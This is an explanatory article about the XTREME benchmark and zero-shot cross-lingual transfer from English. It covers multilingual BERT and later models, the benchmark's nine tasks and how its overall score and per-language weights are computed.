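# XTREME and the testing of multilingual language models by zero-shot transfer from English

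## What is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer?

XTREME is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a common scoring rule, for language models that handle many languages. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, DeepMind and Google Research released it in 2020. It measures how well a model that has learned a task from English examples can do the same task in other languages, from Afrikaans to Yoruba. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no labelled examples of the task in the language it is tested on, called the target language. The language of the training examples is called the source language.

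A labelled example is a piece of text together with the right answer, such as a review marked as positive or a sentence with every noun tagged. People have to supply the answers, and they have mostly done so for English. In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) pointed to English datasets with nearly a million examples for a single task, and thought it nearly impossible to annotate data in every language an international product might encounter. Unlabelled text is much easier to find, and Wikipedia alone has it in more than a hundred languages. In the zero-shot setting, a model therefore learns about many languages from plain text and learns the task from English labels.

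*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) uses English as the source language partly because many tasks have training data only in English, and partly to save computation, since a model then needs training only once per task before it can be tested in all of that task's languages.

### The three steps, with an example

The first step is pretraining, which means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method that several early multilingual models followed. BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) for classification, tagging or search, and it does not write text. The text is first split into word pieces, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. In training, 15% of the pieces are picked at random. Of these, 80% are replaced with a blank symbol, 10% are replaced with a random piece,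 and 10% are left unchanged. The model learns to predict the original pieces from the words on both sides, such as "stay" in "You don't have to ___ there". Nobody has to label the text, because the original pieces are the answers. Some of the picked pieces are not blanked because the blank symbol never appears when people later use the model.

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has the same design as BERT but is trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. It is a multilingual model, meaning one language model pretrained on unlabelled text in many languages at once. According to Wu and Dredze's *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019), all the languages share one vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces and one set of 179 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Some word pieces occur in many languages. "DNA", for example, has its own entry in the vocabulary and means much the same in a Chinese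 article as in an English one. The input has no marker for the language of each sentence, and the training text includes no parallel data (sentences paired with their translations).

The second step is fine-tuning, which means further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. Take natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. XNLI, a collection of such pairs that professional translators carried from English into 14 other languages, contains the English pair "You don't have to stay there." and "You can leave.", with the label *entailment*. The two sentences enter the model as one string, with a special classification symbol at the front. After twelve layers of processing, mBERT has a vector for every piece in the string. The vector of the classification symbol, C, is 768 numbers long and stands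 for the pair as a whole. Fine-tuning adds one small layer on top, a table of weights W with a row for each of the three labels, and computes

p = softmax(C Wᵀ),

where softmax turns three raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W, and usually all the pretrained parameters with it, so that the probability of the right label rises. It does this over 392,702 English pairs. The researchers keep other labelled pairs back as a development set, on which they choose the settings and decide which saved version of the model to keep. In the strict form of the zero-shot setting these pairs are English too.

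The third step is the test. One Swahili pair in XNLI begins "Ni silaha ya plastiki ya moja kwa moja inayopiga risasi", roughly "It is an automatic plastic weapon that fires bullets". The second sentence means that it lasts longer than a metal weapon, which the first sentence doesn't settle, so the label is *neutral*. The pair goes through the same layers and the same W, which fine-tuning has fitted to English pairs only. W will give the right answer if the pair's vector C lies near those of neutral English pairs, but it is of little use if pretraining has put Swahili elsewhere in the vector space.

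Wu and Dredze ran this test with mBERT. It labelled 82.1% of the English pairs correctly and 50.4% of the Swahili ones, the lowest score among the 15 languages. Random guessing would get about a third right. The average across the 14 languages other than English was 65.2%. The transfer gap, which is the English test score minus the average score on the other languages, was therefore 16.9 points.

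### The first results with multilingual BERT

Zero-shot transfer worked before mBERT, but it relied on translated text. In *Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Classification Using Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Eriguchi, Johnson and colleagues took the encoder from a system that translated between English and French and trained a classifier on top of it to label English product reviews as positive or negative. The classifier labelled 81.3% of French reviews correctly, against 85.7% when trained on French reviews. With an encoder that had not first learned to translate, accuracy on French fell to 51.5%, about chance. But the translation encoder had learned from 36 million sentence pairs, and few languages have that much parallel data.

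That is why mBERT's results surprised people. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned it to tag parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in one language and tested it in others. Among English, German, Spanish and Italian, accuracy stayed above 80% for every pairing. After fine-tuning only on Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, mBERT correctly tagged 91.1% of words in Hindi, which uses Devanagari. In-language training, which means fine-tuning on labelled examples in the target language, reached 97.1%. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, so this result mostly measures transfer between scripts. Accuracy was 87.1% from English to Bulgarian, which also involves a change of script, and 49.4% from English to Japanese.

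Pires and colleagues suspected that word order affects transfer, since English and Bulgarian put the verb between subject and object while Japanese puts it last. Their averages only partly support this. Models fine-tuned on a language with the verb in the middle scored 81.6% on other languages of that type and 66.5% on verb-final languages. Models fine-tuned on a verb-final language scored 64.2% on other verb-final languages and 64.0% on the rest, so sharing a word order barely helped. This may be because the verb-final languages, which include Basque, Telugu and Japanese, have too little else in common.

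Wu and Dredze tested mBERT more broadly, on five tasks and 39 languages. On four of the tasks, mBERT beat earlier methods based on word vectors matched across languages, without using any translated text. It was still less accurate without labels in the target language. On part-of-speech tagging, it averaged 84.3% over 14 target languages with only English labels, and 97.4% with in-language training.

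### Why transfer happens

Pires and colleagues proposed that transfer works because languages share word pieces. Numbers, web addresses and names appear in the text of every language, and the model has one vector for each of them. Words that occur near these shared pieces would get similar vectors whatever their language, and the effect would spread to other words. Wu and Dredze found some support for this, since transfer tended to be better for languages that shared more word pieces with English. But this correlation is hard to interpret, because languages that share vocabulary with English usually resemble it in other ways too.

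Karthikeyan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, separated the two by shifting the code of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting text, which they named Fake-English, keeps the grammar, word order and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. They then pretrained small two-language models, pairing either real English or Fake-English with each of Spanish, Hindi and Russian. In further runs they also scrambled the word order during pretraining, or replaced the target-language text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies. The table gives accuracy on XNLI in the target language.

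| What the two languages had in common in pretraining | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces and structure (real English) | 72.3 | 60.1 | 66.4 |
| Structure only (Fake-English) | 70.9 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Fake-English, word order scrambled in both languages | 62.5 | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| Fake-English, target text reduced to word frequencies | 35.4 | 36.3 | 34.4 |

Removing all shared word pieces lowered scores by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. Scrambling lowered them far more. On the task of finding names in text, Hindi fell from 62.9 to 2.9 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many names a system finds with how many of its finds are right. Karthikeyan and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on structural similarity between languages. Removing the shared pieces is a clean experiment with a convincing result. The scrambling experiment is less clean, because scrambled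 text is poor material for learning any grammar, while the sentences used in fine-tuning keep their normal order. Some of the loss may come from a worse model of each language rather than from reduced similarity between the two. "Structure" is also a loose term. In the studies that *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cognitive Processing Complexity* (2023) reviews, it means overlap on a chosen set of grammatical traits, and those studies disagree on how strongly multilingual models represent it.

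Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for the cause of transfer in joint training, where all languages pass through the same layers. They also found that shared strings matter little, since removing them all lowered XNLI accuracy by only about one point. Adding more by swapping in dictionary translations raised accuracy by about three points for English and Chinese, a distant pair. They then gave each language its own copy of the lower layers in an eight-layer network. XNLI accuracy dropped by 3.4 points on average with three layers separate and by 22.6 with six. When they also separated the word-piece vectors, accuracy on Chinese fell to 34.4%, which is about chance.

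A further experiment suggests why shared layers are enough. Wu and colleagues pretrained a separate BERT for each of several languages, then looked for a rotation that would align the vectors of one model with those of another. This rotation is the orthogonal matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, where X and Y hold the vectors of matching words. The fit was good enough for a tagger trained on English vectors to work on rotated Chinese ones, though in most cases less well than with a jointly pretrained model. Separately trained models of different languages therefore learn similarly shaped spaces, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a single model with limited capacity saves room by overlaying these spaces. Pires and colleagues had found a related regularity in mBERT. They averaged the difference between the vectors of English sentences and those of their German translations over 5,000 pairs, and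 added that average to each English vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German vector then belonged to the correct translation more than half of the time.

The two accounts fit together reasonably well. Similar structure would give the languages similar spaces, and joint training would align them. Both imply that transfer should weaken with distance from the source language, as Wu and colleagues observed when they moved from French to Russian to Chinese. The question is still open. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) wrote that the mechanism was not fully understood and listed vocabulary overlap as a point of debate. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) again put the contribution of overlap at a few points.

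### Evaluation before 2020

Four of the studies above tested models on finding names in text, but no two used the same combination of datasets. Pires and colleagues used news text in four European languages and a private collection in 16, Wu and Dredze used the same news text plus a Chinese dataset, Karthikeyan and colleagues used news and social media from a US research programme, and Wu and colleagues mostly used labels that software had derived from Wikipedia. Results could differ even for the same model and task. For part-of-speech tagging from English to Italian with mBERT, Pires and colleagues reported 91.6% and Wu and Dredze 84.7%. They used different versions of the tagged text, which probably explains most of the gap. Readers could not tell from figures like these whether a new method beat an old one by three points.

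Language coverage was narrow too. In *XTREME*, Google's post announcing the benchmark, Johnson and Ruder (2020) observed that researchers had mostly tested general-purpose multilingual models on a few tasks and on similar languages. For some tasks, few other test sets had existed. *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference* (2017) reported no known work on modern inference datasets in any language but English, and introduced a test set of 1,332 English pairs translated into four major languages. Popular datasets also had known flaws. Hu and colleagues noted that models can solve a common news classification test by matching keywords, and that the English data behind XNLI contain superficial cues to the right label. A model that does well on one such dataset may have learned little more than its quirks, which is a reason to test on several.

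In 2019, multilingual models had no common benchmark like those for English. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, averages a model's scores on English tasks such as inference, paraphrase and sentiment, and has a public ranking. The larger version of BERT scored 80.5 on it, compared with 72.8 earlier for OpenAI's GPT. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks.

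## What does XTREME test, and how is its score computed?

Like GLUE, XTREME ranks models publicly by their average result over several tasks. Hu and colleagues assembled it from nine datasets that other researchers had published, and fixed English as the source language for all of them. In two of the tasks the model judges pairs of sentences, in two it labels the words of a sentence, in three it finds the answer to a question in a passage, and in two it matches sentences with their translations.

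### Judging pairs of sentences

XNLI is the inference task on which mBERT got only half of its Swahili answers right. Its score is accuracy, the percentage of pairs labeled correctly, and its test set has 5,010 pairs in each of 15 languages. The other 14 versions are translations of the English, so a Thai pair has the same content and label as its English original. This makes scores easier to compare across languages than in tasks where each language has its own questions.

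PAWS-X (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. This is difficult when the sentences share nearly all their words. In an invented example, "The night train from Lyon to Paris was late" and "The night train from Paris to Lyon was late" are not paraphrases, but a model that only measured word overlap would call them identical. Professional translators put 2,000 English test pairs into German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the test covers seven languages including English. The score is again accuracy, and with only two labels, guessing gets about half of the pairs right.

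Fine-tuning on PAWS-X uses 49,401 English pairs. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the benchmark, notes that PAWS-X also has 296,406 machine-translated training pairs, which are the English set in six other languages. Zero-shot fine-tuning excludes these translated pairs.

### Labelling words

In part-of-speech tagging, the model gives every word one of 17 tags. In another invented example, the Dutch sentence "Zij leest een boek" ("She is reading a book"), the correct tags are pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. The classification layer added in fine-tuning takes a vector for each word instead of one vector for the whole input. The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a project in which more than 200 contributors annotate the grammar of different languages with a single scheme. They label text in each language without translating it.

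XTREME trains models on 21,253 English sentences from this project and tests them in 33 languages, with test sets ranging from 47 to 20,436 sentences. All 17 tags occur in every language's scheme, so the test sets contain no unfamiliar tags, but they do contain unfamiliar sequences of tags because some languages order words differently from English.

In WikiANN, the only task that covers all 40 languages, the model finds the names of people, organisations and places in sentences. It marks each word as the beginning of a name, the continuation of one, or neither. In "Angela Merkel wurde in Hamburg geboren" ("Angela Merkel was born in Hamburg"), "Angela" begins a person's name, "Merkel" continues it, and "Hamburg" begins the name of a place. The sentences come from each language's own Wikipedia, but software labelled them using links between articles and entries in a knowledge base. The training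 set has 20,000 English sentences, and each language has between 1,000 and 10,000 test sentences.

The measure for names is F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's finds that are right, with recall, the share of the real names that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the model marks "Hamburg" correctly but marks only the "Merkel" part of the person's name. A name counts only if the model marks all of it, so one of the two names it marked is correct, and it found one of the two names in the sentence. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 50, although four of the six words have the correct tag. For part-of-speech tagging, Hu and colleagues call the measure F1 in their overview and accuracy in their results by language. The two are equal if one computes F1 word by word, because each wrong tag is then a false positive for one tag and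 a false negative for another.

### Finding answers in a passage

In XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP, each question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is always a span of words from that passage. Fine-tuning adds two sets of weights to the model, one to score each word piece as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. The model returns the span with the highest combined score.

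The two measures are exact match, the percentage of questions where the model's span is the same as a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. For example, if the reference answer were "in March 1887" and the model returned "March 1887", exact match would be 0. Precision would be 1 because both of the model's words are in the reference, and recall would be 2/3 because the model returned two of the three reference words. F1 would then be 80 out of 100.

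XQuAD consists of 240 English paragraphs and 1,190 questions about them, along with professional translations into ten other languages. The English text comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. For both XQuAD and MLQA, models are fine-tuned on SQuAD's 87,599 English training examples.

MLQA covers seven languages. An automatic search of Wikipedia found sentences in other languages that matched English ones. Crowdworkers wrote questions and marked answers in English. The questions were then translated, and the answers were located in the passages of the other languages. A Hindi passage in MLQA therefore comes from the Hindi Wikipedia, while the question about it is translated from English. The test sets have between 4,517 and 11,590 questions per language.

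People wrote the questions in TyDiQA-GoldP directly in each of its nine languages (English, Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu), without translation and without having seen the answers. Someone who has just read a passage tends to reuse its words in the question, which helps a model find the right place. According to Hu and colleagues, questions in TyDiQA-GoldP share about a third as many words with their passages as those in XQuAD, and half as many as those in MLQA. TyDiQA-GoldP also has much less training data, only 3,696 English examples.

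"GoldP" is short for gold passage. In the original version of the task, the model gets a whole Wikipedia article, and some questions have no answer. In the GoldP version, it gets only the passage that contains the answer. This version also leaves out the unanswerable questions, as well as Thai and Japanese, because some of the software fails on languages that don't put spaces between words.

### Matching sentences with their translations

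The two retrieval tasks use the pretrained model without fine-tuning. The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and a program compares the vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). If the model places sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language, a sentence and its translation will have a similarity near 1.

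BUCC is named after a workshop on Building and Using Comparable Corpora, which are text collections in different languages that are not, as a whole, translations of each other. The model is given a large collection of English sentences and another of German, French, Russian or Chinese sentences. The sentences are mostly unrelated, and the model has to find the pairs that are translations. It is scored by F1. Hu and colleagues count five languages for this task, including English, but there are only four scores because English is one side of every pair.

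In Tatoeba, each language has up to 1,000 sentences with English translations. The score is the percentage of sentences whose nearest English vector belongs to the correct translation. The English candidates can be very similar, such as "Tom needed water", "Tom needs water" and "Tom is getting water", which Hugging Face gives as examples from the sets of under-represented languages. Hu and colleagues list 33 languages for Tatoeba in their overview, but their detailed results have 36, as does the Hugging Face copy.

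Retrieval scores depend heavily on how sentence vectors are computed. Hu and colleagues tried two methods with mBERT. The vector of the classification symbol scored below 5 on BUCC in all four languages, while the average of the word vectors in a middle layer scored between 50 and 64. They suspect that the classification symbol keeps the general meaning of a sentence but loses the word-level detail needed to recognise its translation. Their reported BUCC score of 56.7 for mBERT matches the result of averaging the word vectors in the seventh of its twelve layers. Had they used the classification symbol instead, mBERT's overall XTREME score would have been about six points lower.

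### Choosing the tasks and languages

Hu and colleagues chose the tasks and languages by six principles. Tasks had to be difficult enough that models working across languages still fell short of human performance, and diverse enough that a model must transfer the meaning of words in some and of whole sentences in others. Training on any task had to take less than a day on a single graphics processor (GPU), so that people working on low-resource languages with little equipment could take part. Hu and colleagues preferred tasks that cover many languages and language families, and they required a licence that lets researchers use and redistribute the data. The languages also needed enough unlabelled text for pretraining.

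These aims conflict. Professional translation is expensive, and the four datasets that rely on it, XNLI, PAWS-X, XQuAD and MLQA, cover at most 15 languages each. The tasks that cover 33 or more languages use volunteer annotation, automatic labels or existing sentence pairs. Choosing tasks only for wide language coverage would have produced a benchmark made almost entirely of tagging and sentence matching.

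Hu and colleagues chose XTREME's 40 languages from those with the 100 largest Wikipedias as of December 2019, using the number of articles as a rough measure of how much text exists online in each language. This also ensured that models such as mBERT had seen the languages in pretraining. They first took the 19 languages that appeared in at least three of the nine datasets, which were mostly Indo-European or major world languages. They then added 21 languages that appeared in at least one dataset and came from less well represented families, with two or more per family where possible.

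The 40 languages span 12 families, plus Basque and Korean, which XTREME treats as isolates, languages with no known relatives. Sixteen of the 40 are Indo-European. Their Wikipedias range from 5.98 million articles in English to about 30,000 in Yoruba. No language without a sizeable Wikipedia is included, and most of the world's roughly 6,900 languages could not have qualified.

The count of 19 is hard to reproduce because the appendix lists 31 of the final 40 languages as appearing in three or more datasets. Hu and colleagues probably made their initial selection from an earlier version of the collection.

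A language counts as "covered" if at least one task has test data in it. For Burmese and Malay, the only such task is WikiANN, so XTREME tests only whether a model can find names in those languages. To compare all 40 languages on harder tasks, Hu and colleagues also machine-translated the English test sets of XNLI and XQuAD into the languages those datasets lacked. These translations are for analysis and do not count toward the score. In the instructions for the benchmark's code, Google warns users not to treat them as ground truth.

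### The rules

Researchers may pretrain on any amount and kind of unlabelled text. Hu and colleagues ask them to disclose what they used, especially parallel data or any other signal that links languages, and advise against using labelled data for a target task beyond what the benchmark provides. Teams may still use labelled data for other tasks, for example by fine-tuning on a different English dataset before turning to the nine tasks.

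The model is then fine-tuned on each task's English training set, and all tuning choices should depend on English development data. These choices include the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the number of passes through the data. Hu and colleagues generally settled on two passes for mBERT. Choosing the settings that work best on, say, Swahili development data would use Swahili labels and break the zero-shot condition, even if the model never trained on them.

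XQuAD somewhat complicates this rule because its test questions are translated from SQuAD's English development set. A team that tunes on the full SQuAD development set therefore chooses its settings using the English originals of questions on which its model will later be tested in translation.

To enter the ranking, a team submits a folder with its model's predictions for each task and language, and the organisers compare them with the correct labels. The download script removes the labels from the test data and shuffles the sentences in the retrieval tasks, which Google describes as a guard against accidental evaluation on the test sets. Anyone can still look up the answers, because the original datasets are public. The organisers also cannot tell from the predictions how a team tuned its model. They trust teams to follow the rule of tuning only on English, which Hu and colleagues word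 as encouragement.

### Computing the overall score

The overall score is an average of averages. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, describe the two steps: first the mean over languages within each task, then the mean over tasks. In symbols,

S = (1/9) Σₜ (1/Nₜ) Σₗ sₜₗ,

where sₜₗ is the model's score on task t in language l, and Nₜ is the number of languages in the task. For the three question-answering tasks, s is the mean of F1 and exact match. The table gives the figures that Hu and colleagues report for mBERT, together with the share of the overall score that depends on a single language's result in each task, which is 1/(9Nₜ).

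| Task | Languages in the average | mBERT's result | Enters the score as | Weight of one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 15 | accuracy 65.4 | 65.4 | 0.74% |
| PAWS-X | 7 | accuracy 81.9 | 81.9 | 1.59% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 33 | F1 71.5 | 71.5 | 0.34% |
| WikiANN | 40 | F1 62.2 | 62.2 | 0.28% |
| XQuAD | 11 | F1 64.5, exact match 49.4 | 56.95 | 1.01% |
| MLQA | 7 | F1 61.4, exact match 44.2 | 52.8 | 1.59% |
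| TyDiQA-GoldP | 9 | F1 59.7, exact match 43.9 | 51.8 | 1.23% |
| BUCC | 4 | F1 56.7 | 56.7 | 2.78% |
| Tatoeba | 36 | accuracy 38.7 | 38.7 | 0.31% |

The nine entries in the fourth column average 59.8 (537.95 / 9), the overall score in the paper. The average would be 62.4 if the question-answering tasks were scored by F1 alone. The first calculation also reproduces, to within rounding, the overall scores Hu and colleagues report for the other three models they tested by zero-shot transfer.

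Google Research lists mBERT at 59.6 on the public ranking and also gives a score for each of the four task groups. Three of the group scores match the paper's figures, but word labelling is 66.3 instead of 66.9, which accounts for the 0.2 missing from the overall score. The overall score is a mean over the nine tasks, since the mean of the four group scores would be 60.4. Question answering therefore makes up a third of the total, and each of the other groups makes up two ninths.

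A few rows of the ranking do not follow this formula. The top score, 93.3 for humans, is the mean of three group scores, because nobody had estimated human performance on WikiANN or the retrieval tasks. Averaging the six tasks that do have estimates, as the formula would require, gives 91.8. These estimates come largely from English data, so they are weak evidence of how well a Thai or Swahili speaker would do. Google's mT5, a model that generates text, has results only for sentence pairs (89.8) and question answering (73.6). Its overall score of 40.9 is the average of these two scores and a zero for each of the two missing groups.

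The average also includes English in seven of the nine tasks, all except retrieval, although testing a model in English after fine-tuning it in English involves no transfer. On XNLI, for example, mBERT averages 65.4 over all 15 languages and 64.3 without English, and the score uses the first figure. Leaving English out of every task would lower mBERT's overall score from 59.8 to 58.4. The transfer gap compares English with the other languages, so a better English result raises a model's overall score but also widens its gap.

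### How much each language counts

Since every task has the same weight, a language's result counts for more in a task that covers few languages. A point gained in one PAWS-X language adds almost six times as much to the overall score as a point gained in one WikiANN language, and a point in one BUCC language adds ten times as much. A language's weight doesn't depend on its number of test sentences, so in part-of-speech tagging the language with 47 test sentences counts as much as the one with 20,436.

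Adding up these weights over all the tasks that include a language gives its total share of the score.

| Language | Tasks that include it | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| German, Mandarin | 8 each | 8.6% each |
| English | 7 | 6.8% |
| Russian | 7 | 6.7% |
| French | 6 | 6.0% |
| Swahili | 4 | 2.6% |
| Tamil | 3 | 0.9% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.6% |
| Burmese, Malay | 1 each | 0.3% each |

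German counts about 31 times as much as Burmese. Russian and English both appear in seven tasks, but Russian gets a large part of its share from BUCC, where it is one of only four languages. German, Russian, English, Spanish and Arabic, the five languages at the top of the table, make up 48% of the score. Nineteen of the 40 languages appear in no tasks other than part-of-speech tagging, WikiANN and Tatoeba, and together they account for 15%.

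mBERT scores an F1 of only 3.6 at recognizing Thai names in WikiANN, against an average of 62.2 across the task's languages. Raising Thai to that average would add 0.16 points to the overall XTREME score. A team could gain as much by improving one BUCC language by six points.

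## How well did models transfer from English when XTREME appeared?

XLM-R Large was the best zero-shot model in 2020, with an overall score of 68.2 compared with an estimated human score of 93.3. Hu and colleagues tested it alongside three other models when they released the benchmark. Later models have scored above 85.

mBERT and XLM both learned from Wikipedia, in about 100 languages each. XLM has a larger vocabulary and 828 million parameters, more than four times as many as mBERT. XLM-R Large learned from web text in 100 languages, more than ten times as much text as XLM had. MMTE, the massively multilingual translation encoder, is the part of a translation system that reads the sentence to be translated. It learned from parallel data in 103 languages. The table gives each model's average over all of a task's languages, with F1 and exact match for the question-answering tasks.

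| Task | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R Large | MMTE | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 65.4 | 69.1 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| PAWS-X | 81.9 | 80.9 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 97.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 71.5 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 97.0 |
| WikiANN | 62.2 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 58.3 | none |
| XQuAD | 64.5 / 49.4 | 59.8 / 44.3 | 76.6 / 60.8 | 64.4 / 46.2 | 91.2 / 82.3 |
| MLQA | 61.4 / 44.2 | 48.5 / 32.6 | 71.6 / 53.2 | 60.3 / 41.4 | 91.2 / 82.3 |
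| TyDiQA-GoldP | 59.7 / 43.9 | 43.6 / 29.1 | 65.1 / 45.0 | 58.1 / 43.8 | 90.1 / none |
| BUCC | 56.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 59.8 | none |
| Tatoeba | 38.7 | 32.6 | 57.3 | 37.9 | none |
| Overall | 59.8 | 55.7 | 68.2 | 59.5 | 93.3 |

XLM was the largest model but came last, mainly because of its low scores on question answering. XLM-R scored 12.5 points higher, which suggests that the amount of training text mattered more than the number of parameters. However, XLM-R also doesn't use XLM's language markers, which may account for some of the difference. MMTE was trained on translations but was no better than mBERT at finding them in Tatoeba.

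XLM-R's lead over mBERT varied widely by task. It was 18.6 points on Tatoeba and 13.8 on XNLI, but only 3.2 on WikiANN and 2.3 on part-of-speech tagging. These last two tasks make up two ninths of the overall score but accounted for about 7% of XLM-R's overall lead.

### Where the human estimates come from

Hu and colleagues took their human performance figures from the datasets behind XTREME's tasks rather than measuring people on XTREME itself, and they considered English performance a reasonable proxy for other languages. The figures don't all measure the same thing.

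The XNLI figure comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), in which Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 English inference pairs, and Nangia and Bowman scored the majority vote. They considered the result conservative because the workers were not experts. But a majority vote also hides individual mistakes, so 92.8 is not a typical person's score.

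For PAWS-X, the figure is a rate of agreement. *PAWS* (2019) reports that individual raters agreed with the majority of five on 97.5% of judgments about English sentence pairs built by swapping words. The rate was 94.7% before the researchers removed every pair on which fewer than four raters agreed. Each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

The human F1 score of 91.2 for question answering comes from SQuAD. *SQuAD* (2016) describes the method, which treats one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as correct. Most of the mismatches came from extra words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where others had marked "monsoon trough". The human score is not an upper limit, since English models passed it in September 2018 and reached 95.4 in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Hu and colleagues reused the human score for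 MLQA because MLQA's answers have the same format as SQuAD's.

TyDiQA-GoldP is the only XTREME task with human scores from each language. *TyDi QA* (2020) reports human F1 scores from 82.0 in Korean to 97.1 in Telugu. They average 90.9 without English and 90.1 with it, and XTREME uses 90.1.

The 97% that *XTREME* uses for tagging in 33 languages is a conventional figure for English newspaper text. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning (2011) traced it to a note in an early release of the Penn Treebank, a tagged corpus, that put the error rate at about 3%. He thought 97% might be too high, since two people tagging the same text independently had disagreed on 7.2% of the tags.

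*XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the benchmark, put the gap between XLM-R and humans at roughly 25 points (93.3 minus 68.2). But XLM-R's 68.2 includes its low scores on three tasks that have no human score. On the other six, with TyDiQA-GoldP scored by F1, XLM-R averages 72.6, about 19 points below the human average of 91.8.

### The transfer gap

The transfer gap needs no human estimate. For a task t with Nₜ languages, it is

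Gₜ = sₜ(English) − (1/(Nₜ − 1)) Σₗ sₜₗ,

where the sum runs over every language except English. On XNLI, mBERT scored 80.8 in English and an average of 64.3 in the other 14 languages, so its gap was 16.5 points. A gap of zero would mean that nothing was lost in transfer. The table gives the gaps that Hu and colleagues published, based on exact match for question answering.

| Task | mBERT | XLM-R Large |
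|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| PAWS-X | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| XQuAD | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| MLQA | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| Average of the five tasks above | 21.1 | 14.3 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| WikiANN | 23.6 | 19.8 |

A few of these figures do not match the paper's results by language, which put XLM-R's gap on PAWS-X at 9.7 instead of 12.4 and the two tagging gaps at 24.7 and 23.0. With either set of figures, XLM-R narrowed the tagging gap by less than two points.

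On TyDiQA-GoldP, XLM-R had a smaller gap than mBERT between English and the other languages, but about three quarters of that improvement came from a lower English score. XLM-R's exact match in English was 56.8, compared with 63.6 for mBERT, while its average for the other languages was 43.5, compared with 41.5. Korean lowered XLM-R's average. Its exact match in Korean was 10.9, compared with 50.0 for mBERT, although it did much better than mBERT on Korean paraphrases. The low score may be due to how the software extracted Korean answers.

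Hu and colleagues advise taking the gaps "with a grain of salt". In tagging, WikiANN, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP, each language has its own test set, so a lower score may only mean that the test was harder. *TyDi QA* rules out comparing scores across its languages, because the questions, the quality of the annotators and the amount of Wikipedia content all differ. On TyDiQA-GoldP, people scored 84.2 in English and 90.9 on average in the other languages, a gap of −6.7, so a gap of zero would not mean perfect transfer.

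XNLI and XQuAD avoid this problem because they use the same examples in every language, which also lets researchers compare a model's answers to the same example across languages. On XNLI's development set, mBERT was right in another language on 71.8% of the pairs it got right in English. On the pairs it got wrong in English, it did about as well as random guessing. Roughly nine in ten of its correct answers in other languages were thus on pairs it also got right in English. On XQuAD, it was right in another language on about 60% of the questions it got right in English and 20% of the rest.

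### Why tagging barely improved

Hu and colleagues suspected that tagging is hard to transfer because other languages combine the 17 tags in sequences that are unfamiliar from English. They took three-tag sequences from the development data of English and 24 other languages, and computed mBERT's accuracy separately on those that occur in the English training data and those that do not.

In English, accuracy was 90.3% on familiar sequences and 63.0% on unfamiliar ones, compared with averages of 50.6% and 12.1% in the other languages. In Spanish, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 10.6%, and in Japanese mBERT got 16.3% of the familiar sequences right and none of the unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models struggle to transfer to the syntax of other languages. This would explain why ten times as much unlabelled text helped so little, since that text adds no new tagged sequences.

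The test supports only part of this explanation. Models also did worse on unfamiliar sequences in English, where scores fell by 27 points, compared with 38 in the other languages. Even on familiar sequences, they scored 40 points lower in the other languages than in English. Much of the shortfall must therefore have another cause, such as failing to recognise what kind of word a foreign word is.

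The small average gain also combines large gains in some languages with large losses in others. XLM-R's tagging accuracy was 11.8 points higher than mBERT's in Basque, 11.3 higher in Arabic and 9.2 higher in Hindi. Accuracy fell in other languages, and none of the newer models beat mBERT in Japanese or Yoruba. The same pattern appears on WikiANN, where XLM-R's F1 was 19.5 points higher than mBERT's in Urdu but 15.6 lower in Malay, 11.3 lower in Yoruba and 9.6 lower in Mandarin.

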